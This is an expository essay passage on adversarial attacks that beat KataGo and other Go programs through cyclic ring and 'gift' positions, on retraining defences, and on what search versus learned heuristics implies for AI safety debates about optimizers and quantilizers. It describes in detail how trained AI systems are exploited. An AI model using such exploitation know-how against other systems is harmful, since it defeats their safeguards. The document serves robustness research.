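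Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analysed the adversary's games. In a typical win, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

1. The adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its winning chance passed 90% before move 10.
2. At move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that by normal standards could not survive. Elsewhere, it played close to the edge, so KataGo took the centre.
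3. From move 74, the adversary used these apparently lost stones to help surround the KataGo stones around them. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's stones came to loop around the small group and connect back to themselves.
4. At move 189, the adversary closed the trap. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that, in Pelrine's judgement, a person who had played for a few months might find.

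The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could no longer recover. In most games of this kind, its value head predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's author, suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties several times because it doesn't detect the repetition. It therefore evaluates the group as very safe.

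Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself caused the error. In positions with a ring, they recoloured or moved one stone, which broke the ring but left the fight practically the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. A few of the network's internal signals in layer 26 also changed sharply, and the same signals changed after KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions. This is good evidence that the shape matters, but it doesn't confirm that the network counts liberties twice.

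The search cannot easily correct the mistake, because every position it reaches before the capture still contains the ring, and the value head overrates them all. The policy head learned from the same games, so it probably also gives low priors to the moves that lead to the capture. The search has to find the whole sequence while its estimates favour other lines.

The adversary is otherwise a very weak player. As a public bot on the KGS server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked as a novice. It won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against, though even these few wins are remarkable for a player of its strength.

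Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way, so the weakness is not specific to KataGo.

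### How much more search helps

The table gives the adversary's win rate against the same KataGo network without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

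The adversary's win rate of 97.3% when KataGo uses 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, and its win rate of 72% at ten million visits corresponds to a lead of about 160. That increase in visits is about 11 doublings, so each doubling gained KataGo roughly 40 points against the adversary, compared with about 240 against other KataGo networks.

Part of that gain may not come from better judgement. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the raw policy, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also happen to build fewer rings when it searches longer, without evaluating them any better.

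Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. They then ran longer searches on these positions. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. Longer search therefore corrects some of the errors, though Pelrine chose the positions by hand and favoured ones with a clear right answer.

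The losses in this test were against an older adversary, which had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits. The final adversary sets deeper traps. In 25 games it won against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 games at lower visit counts. If each turn has five plausible moves, looking two moves further ahead multiplies the number of lines of play to search by 25.

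The adversary seems to have learned this during training. Around halfway through, it consistently beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, by capturing groups that KataGo could have saved up to the last move, but it almost never won when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It began to win against KataGo with longer searches only near the end of training, once its traps needed at least three moves to complete.

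Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and had it search each one with a billion, around a hundred times as many as is typical in computer tournaments. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary's win rate understates how often KataGo reaches a losing position. Of the nine games the adversary lost to KataGo with a million visits, it had a winning position in five and then made a mistake. When it predicted KataGo's replies more accurately, by running a search for KataGo's moves too, it found the correct move in all five positions.

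### What counts as harder to exploit

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define exploitability as how well a player does against its worst possible opponent. This definition is too strict to be useful in chess or Go. As they point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. By this measure, search doesn't make a program less exploitable unless it makes the program perfect.

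They suggest measuring instead how hard it is to learn to beat a player. Their method resembles the one that produced KataGo's adversaries. In two small games, a simplified form of poker and Liar's Dice, the trained opponent achieved between 86% and nearly 100% of the best possible opponent's result.

Timbers and colleagues also used the method on a copy of AlphaZero that they had trained to play Go. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The win rate fell more than it did against KataGo over the same range, since the cyclic adversary still won almost every game at 4,096 visits. But the opponents were trained differently and played against systems of different strength, so the comparison doesn't show that AlphaZero is safer. More training could plausibly have produced a stronger opponent.

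Search makes a program harder to exploit in practice because it also increases the computation needed to train an attacker. The adversary must play training games against the program it is learning to beat, and every game takes more computation when that program searches longer. In one experiment in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), quadrupling KataGo's visits slightly more than quadrupled the training computation the adversary needed.

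The attacker does this computation only once, but the defender has to run the longer search on every move of every game. A person who learns the attack from game records, as Pelrine did, needs almost no computation.

### Retraining KataGo on ring positions

Since the main error is in the network, KataGo's developers tried to correct it there. In December 2022, they began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which an adversary was carrying out the cyclic attack. Wu spent hours adding similar examples with different numbers of liberties.

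By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against a new KataGo network playing without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. A tiny share of the training games had protected the new network from this adversary far better than ten million visits per move had protected the old one. This supports the view that the main problem was inaccurate evaluations by the value head rather than too little search.

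Wang and colleagues then continued the adversary's training against the new networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of 400 games against networks using 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 against networks using 100,000. It again won by capturing a ring, which now formed at the side of the board instead of in the corner. The extra training lowered the adversary's win rate against the old KataGo network from 97% to 56%.

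Tseng and colleagues then attacked newer KataGo networks, which had received more than twice as much training on such positions. They also tested two other defences. The table shows how their new adversaries performed.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
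| May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo unnecessarily lets the adversary capture two of its stones, and then needs to capture one stone back. That would repeat an earlier position, which most rule sets forbid. While KataGo can't recapture, the adversary brings one of its own lost groups back to life.

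KataGo trained with this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule makes illegal. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. Against long searches, this attack works less well than the cyclic ones, probably because the punishment comes sooner.

Wu added positions from the gift and cyclic attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another adversary, using a larger, oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against the May network, which had trained on those positions and was searching with 65,536 visits.

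### An arms race in training

Training on particular positions might fail only because it covers too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

With at least 16 visits per move, KataGo learned to beat almost every adversary it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. It rarely won every game, even though any amateur could beat these adversaries. The final round's adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Its ring surrounded a much smaller group than in earlier rounds. A person would barely notice the difference and would defend in the same way, but KataGo had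 not learned a defence that carried over.

The researchers also trained an adversary that had never met any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. Using less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, it won 81% of games against 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%, and its progress had stalled after 1,401 GPU-days. The other adversary won 42% against a search 16 times as long, so this one's failure is weak evidence that search combined with retraining will stop other attacks.

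Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a program might become secure if it could train against a large enough collection of attacks, which would require a way of generating them with much less computation.

### Why so many programs share the weakness

ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo all use convolutional networks. Wu suggested that such networks may learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large rings. To test the idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program plays with 32,768 visits at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

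The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer-based Go program, beat it in 2.5% of games when the program used 512 search visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't fully explain the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still learn to judge ring-shaped groups of stones correctly.

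The remaining possible cause is self-play. KataGo seldom saw an opponent wait for an early pass, and it would also have seldom met one that sets up rings, so its games would contain too few examples to teach either head that a ring can be in danger. This would also be consistent with the three tic-tac-toe networks misjudging the same positions.

A lack of training examples does not fully explain the blind spot, because KataGo continued to misjudge new kinds of ring after its training had included many examples of old ones. Tseng and colleagues recommend training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the current network, which would test whether self-play causes the problem. They also recommend defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning.

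## What the comparison says about heuristics and optimizers

People who worry about AI in general are interested in how game programs play with and without search because they hope to learn something about other systems. In *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, a forum poster asked how well AlphaZero would play with its search turned off, and thought the answer would bear on how powerful an AI can be without a search process. Game programs are unusual because anyone can remove their search and leave the rest in place. With most trained systems, nobody knows whether the network contains anything like a search.

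An argument from games to those other systems needs three premises:

1. The two modes use the same weights and differ only in how much they optimize.
2. Search makes play less typical and more literal about its goal.
3. Similar signs in another trained system would therefore reveal that it is optimizing, not just following learned habits.

### What else changes when the search is on

Search gives the program information without adding learned knowledge, because the program uses the rules to reach new positions and score finished games. When search finds a mate that the policy head missed, the program has both optimized more and evaluated positions that the raw policy never received as input.

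Jacob and colleagues fixed the number of visits and changed only how closely the search followed the prior. When it followed the prior least closely, it matched human moves less often. This drop therefore came from the greater influence of the estimated values, though these were rough after so short a search.

The raw policy also optimizes a little, because playing the top move means taking the maximum of a list of probabilities. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a tournament in which Leela's T82 network was rated 2,268 when it always played its top move and 1,367 when it sampled moves from the same probabilities. That difference of about 900 points is larger than the 566 points T82 gained from a 400-visit search.

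In a self-play network, those probabilities are also learned from earlier searches, so the first premise holds only if "how much they optimize" means how much they optimize when choosing.

### Strange moves and misread goals

The usual worry about strong optimizers is that their stated goal leaves something out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

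The rules of Go define winning completely, and winning was exactly what people wanted AlphaGo to do. A surprising winning move like Move 37 is evidence that human habits differ from the best way to reach that goal, not that the program is pursuing the wrong one. Slack moves come closest to showing a wrong goal, but they give up only points that don't affect who wins.

Unusual behaviour does more harm when other people rely on the usual kind. Jacob and colleagues mention a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the conventions of human drivers instead of whatever solution it would reach by training against copies of itself. Cars trained that way could settle on a convention that works among themselves and still crash into human drivers. Behaving typically is therefore part of the car's goal, which it isn't in a two-player game like chess.

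The value head is a closer parallel to a flawed goal. A search that can't reach the end of the game maximizes an estimate of the result, and the estimate can be wrong. On the flight website from the first section, the cheapest itinerary may disappoint the traveller because it includes a night in an airport or because somebody mistyped the price. Comparing more itineraries makes both problems more likely. The value head's errors are like the mistyped prices.

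Self-play tends to correct errors in the value head. If the search keeps steering toward a position that the value head overrates, the program loses games from there, and training on those losses lowers the estimate. A wrong goal doesn't get corrected this way. For example, a program told only to find the cheapest flight may book one with an overnight wait, and the outcome won't count as an error because the flight really was cheap. We can therefore learn a fair amount from games about optimizing an inaccurate estimate of the right goal, but very little about optimizing the wrong goal.

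Even the estimates cause less trouble than the argument implies, since search removed nearly all of the raw policy's mistakes in the four-piece chess endings. Errors persist mainly where self-play rarely produces the losses that would lead training to correct them, as with KataGo's errors on ring-shaped groups.

### Does AlphaZero aim at winning?

The second premise assumes that the program has a goal it can take literally. Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) disputes a related assumption, that training a system with rewards, as in reinforcement learning, makes it seek reward. In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that AlphaZero obviously does optimize its reward, and that Turner's side was treating planning and search as minor details when advanced AI would certainly use both.

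Turner answered that AlphaZero is no exception. The network learns from wins and losses to evaluate positions, and the search builds on those evaluations. The whole system doesn't necessarily optimize the reward directly, because it might be pursuing something that was only correlated with reward during training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would agree with Gwern if most of the "optimization power" came from a search on the reward itself.

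Gwern replied that a long enough search does this, because the growing tree eventually reaches the real end of every line, and errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the result. Such a program will sacrifice pieces if that wins the game. The network is only "a cache or an amortization of the search algorithm", and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes.

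Gwern is right about the limit of infinite search, but practical search budgets are very far from it. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five ring positions after a billion visits to each, so at any practical budget the program plays toward whatever positions its value head rates highly.

"Amortization" fits what Leela's policy head does, but "cache" is also the wrong word, because a cache would return the answer that search gave. The policy head only guesses at that answer, and in the forgotten puzzles it guesses wrong even though a new search with the training settings finds the right move almost every time.

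AlphaZero regularly sacrifices several pawns for a long-term advantage, which counts against the idea that it values pieces for their own sake. KataGo's ring error fits Turner's description better. Its value head seems to respond to a feature that safe groups normally have, even when a group is about to die.

How much of the optimization comes from the search depends on how it is counted. In the same discussion, Turner proposes calling a system of this kind "reward-driven" if it is effective and most of its optimization comes from the search rather than the evaluation of positions, and points out that AlphaZero was still extremely good without search. Leela's ratings appear to support this point. A player that applies T82's policy head to the input, before any layer has processed it, is rated 351. The 15 layers raise that by about 1,900 points, and 400 visits of search add 566 more. In KataGo,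 however, 512 visits add 1,762 points.

Both figures count strength the network gained from searches during training as the network's own. If we count those searches as search too, nearly everything AlphaZero learned came from search, and we can't use ratings to decide between the two ways of counting.

Beren Millidge, who wrote *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, argued in the comments that AlphaGo-style programs combine direct optimization with learned heuristics. The heuristics guide a search that directly maximizes reward, and the search results then train the heuristics. Millidge expects future AI to develop in this direction and sees most of the danger there. Turner asked why direct optimization should start to work at scale when it hadn't before.

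Evidence from games can't settle Turner's question, because games are unusually easy to plan in. The program has a perfect simulator, a short list of legal moves and no hidden information. Millidge writes that planning has worked much less well where there are very many possible actions, or where chance and hidden information matter, and predicts that advanced AI will rely mostly on amortization with some planning on top.

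### Why a pattern-matcher helps a maximizer

In this debate, a consequentialist is an agent that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. faul sname (2023), in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, was surprised to find that AlphaGo is only partly one. The value network estimates how good an outcome is, and the simulated games work out which outcomes follow from a move. The policy network only recognizes which moves are normal, yet AlphaGo plays much better with it than without it.

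Most commenters said the policy network is used to save computation, since rating every move with the value network would take up to 361 passes instead of one. In one position from the AlphaGo paper, the policy network gave a probability of about 35% to the move that turned out best. That is roughly 126 times what the move would get if all 361 points were equally likely, so a search guided by the network spends far fewer visits on weak moves.

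The explanation faul sname preferred is that the policy network protects the program from errors in the value network. Suppose that AlphaGo is losing, but the value network's estimate doesn't fully reflect this. Moves that hide the loss will get higher ratings than moves that improve the real chances but expose the weakness. The policy network will steer the search away from the moves that hide the loss if its training examples from good players didn't include them.

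The policy head probably both saves search time and protects the search from moves the value head overrates, but the evidence from chess favours the time-saving explanation. Leela's "valuehead" mode beats its policy head, so errors in the value head can't be the main limit on its play at that depth. Go has far more moves, which gives the value head more chances to overrate one. Running KataGo with the same prior for every move would help to separate the explanations. With enough extra visits, this version should catch up if the policy head only saves time, but should keep choosing overrated moves if the policy head also protects the search.

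An article from the Future of Life Institute argues that the best explanation of any AlphaGo move is that it leads to a winning board later. On this account, knowing how AlphaGo computes a move doesn't further help an observer predict it, because anyone who could predict a systematic difference between AlphaGo's moves and winning ones would have found a weakness in its play.

This is a problem for the third premise. If the article is right, we can tell how a program chose its moves from their style only where it falls short of the best play. Two perfect players, one searching and one playing from memory, would differ only in their choice among equally good moves. KataGo is well short of perfect, and the cyclic attack exploits a systematic error that an amateur can learn to predict. But that error reflects a flaw in the value head that the raw policy shares.

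### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. It is an agent meant to get some of the benefit of optimizing while staying close to behaviour people already trust. It needs a measure of how good each option is, a fraction *q*, and a base distribution, which gives each option a probability (for example, how often a trusted person would choose it).

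The quantilizer ranks the options by the measure and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to *q*, counting only part of the last option's probability if necessary. It then draws one at random, in proportion to the base probabilities it kept. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

No option can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

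probability of *a* ≤ P(*a*) / *q*

On average, the quantilizer also causes at most 1/*q* times as much harm as options drawn from the base distribution, even if the measure leaves out that harm completely.

The table compares this with tree search in the three-move example, where A, B and C have estimated values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. The last two columns give the average true value of the chosen move when C's estimate is right and when C is really worth 0.30. The tree search figures are for a program that picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count.

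| Method | A | B | C | C worth 0.60 | C worth 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Search, 100 visits | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Search, 10,000 visits | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Search, 1,000,000 visits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

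A short search and a mild quantilizer do about the same thing here, but they differ more as computation grows. The penalty for leaving the prior shrinks with more visits, so a long search can make C almost twenty times as likely as the prior did. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can make it at most ten times as likely, however much computation goes into the estimates. A search could imitate this limit by raising the constant *c* in proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The penalty would then stay roughly the same, and extra visits would only improve the estimates.

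Quantilizers also use only the order of the estimates, not their size. If the value head rated C at 0.95 instead of 0.60, both quantilizers in the table would choose as before, but the search with 100 visits would raise C's share from 9% to about 60%. This difference matters if the most overrated options are also the most dangerous.

The drawback of a quantilizer is that it rarely finds anything brilliant. With *q* = 0.1 and AlphaGo's estimate of one in 10,000 as the move's prior probability, it would play Move 37 at most once in a thousand tries, no matter how good the move was. Overrated options are also still more likely than others to end up in the top tenth. A quantilizer is worth using over plain imitation when good options are fairly common in the base distribution and clearly better than the average one.

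The limit applies to a single choice. A program that quantilizes every move with *q* = 0.5 can double the probability of each one, so over 40 moves it can make a particular line about a trillion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For the limit to cover a whole game, the program would have to draw a complete strategy at the start.

Chess and Go are poor tests of quantilizers because the worst a maximizer's mistakes can do is lose a game. In the table, a search of a million visits is better than the prior on average as long as C's estimate is right at least 68% of the time. The case for a quantilizer depends on outcomes like the market crash, which can be far worse than anything the measure records.

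The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. KataGo's raw policy always loses to the cyclic adversary, so a guarantee of doing at most ten times as badly gives no protection there. A base distribution that is safe in ordinary situations may be unsafe in those an opponent chooses.

### Search inside the policy network

The third premise extends the comparison to systems whose search, if any, is in the weights. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a forum discussion that AlphaZero without its tree search plays at about the level of an International Master, the chess title below grandmaster. Hubinger suspected that the policy network already does some search internally and would have to search more to match the full program.

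Another participant thought that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, and that a larger network would have less need for anything like search. A third proposed a game in which heuristics alone seem unable to do this. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn a hash function scrambles the string into a new one. After ten turns, one player wins if the first bit of the result is 1.

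Scrambling leaves no patterns to learn, so a player has to try the possible endings. There are only 1,024 of them, so a search can check them all quickly. A network could memorize the answers if the game always started from the same string, but if the string were random each time, the network would have to do the scrambling itself for many different endings.

Chess has many patterns, but some positions resemble the hash game because the result depends on the exact moves. T82's look-ahead supports Hubinger's guess that the network does some search-like computation, although it follows only one or two short lines, far short of a tree. Researchers could easily test his other claim, that stronger networks must search more, by running the same probes on Leela networks of different strengths and checking whether the stronger ones represent moves further ahead.

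Millidge's post argues that current networks are badly suited to containing a powerful search, because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps and can't loop or branch. It also warns that larger networks or new designs may change this, and that a system could then be more of an optimizer than its training suggests. Others reply that nobody knows what an internal search would require, so a network's architecture is weak evidence against one.

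### Signs that might carry over

An observer who can't switch the search off has to tell the two modes apart by outward signs. The table rates four possible signs by how well they do this in chess and Go.

| Sign | Raw policy | Tree search | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing options with a low prior | Never, if it plays its top move | Often, and sometimes with a tiny prior | Well, if the observer can read the network's own prior |
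| Sensitivity to compute | One pass, always the same answer | Moves and strength change with visits | Well, if the extra compute goes into comparing outcomes |
| Literal pursuit of the goal | Has probably learned slack moves from search | Slack moves when far ahead | Poorly |
| Type of error | Misses short tactics | Trusts estimates that are wrong along a whole line | Moderately |

A move's low prior probability is evidence of search only if the prior comes from the right baseline. An observer who compared the moves of AlphaZero's raw policy with human games would find many improbable ones and might conclude that it was searching, although none are improbable under its own priors. Most trained systems don't come with a separate record of their first guess, so an observer would have to build one, perhaps by training a copy to imitate people.

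Better answers from more computation also don't prove that a system compares outcomes. T82's last three layers double its rating without any tree search, and much of the gain may come from better pattern recognition.

Literal pursuit of the goal is the sign of an optimizer that people worry about most, and games provide the least evidence on it. One could measure it directly by taking positions that KataGo has already won, turning off its bonus for extra points, and counting the points it gives away with 1 visit per move and with 10,000. If the raw policy (1 visit) gives away as many points as the search, the network has learned to pursue the goal literally even without search.

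After the fact, the type of error is the best way to tell the modes apart. An error that disappears with a few hundred visits was probably caused by missing calculation, and one that survives a million is probably in the value head. This test requires a search that can be increased, which an observer of another system doesn't have.

The table omits brittleness because brittle play does not distinguish heuristics from optimizers. The cyclic adversary beats KataGo in most games with or without search. A bizarre collapse therefore does not show that a system is following rote habits, since KataGo collapses even with a long search, or that it is an out-of-control optimizer, since the raw policy collapses too.

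Changing the goal would probably be a better test than any of these. In chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move has no legal move and isn't in check. Suppose a new rule made stalemate a win for the player who delivers it. A search that applied the new rule would immediately start playing for any stalemate it found within its tree, while the policy head would keep avoiding stalemate in won positions until it was retrained. The rule has to be absent from the network's training, because KataGo takes some scoring rules as input and its raw policy can adjust to those.

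The trained systems closest to this comparison are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes the language model as a policy that guides a search over possible chains of reasoning, with training that puts successful chains back into the weights, much as self-play does with visit counts. Millidge calls step-by-step reasoning a very basic form of direct optimization. The training signal is different, though. According to notes to a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move, so training doesn't have to work out which of many steps led to the right answer. Short searches can be an exception, because they can make a policy worse. A model that reasons in text also has no rules engine to compute where a step leads, and the same network usually proposes and judges each step.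 Varying the length of the reasoning is the closest equivalent to varying the number of visits, but the extra text may help by comparing options or just by giving the network more passes to compute with. An answer that changes with longer reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of optimizing than a chess move that changes with more visits.
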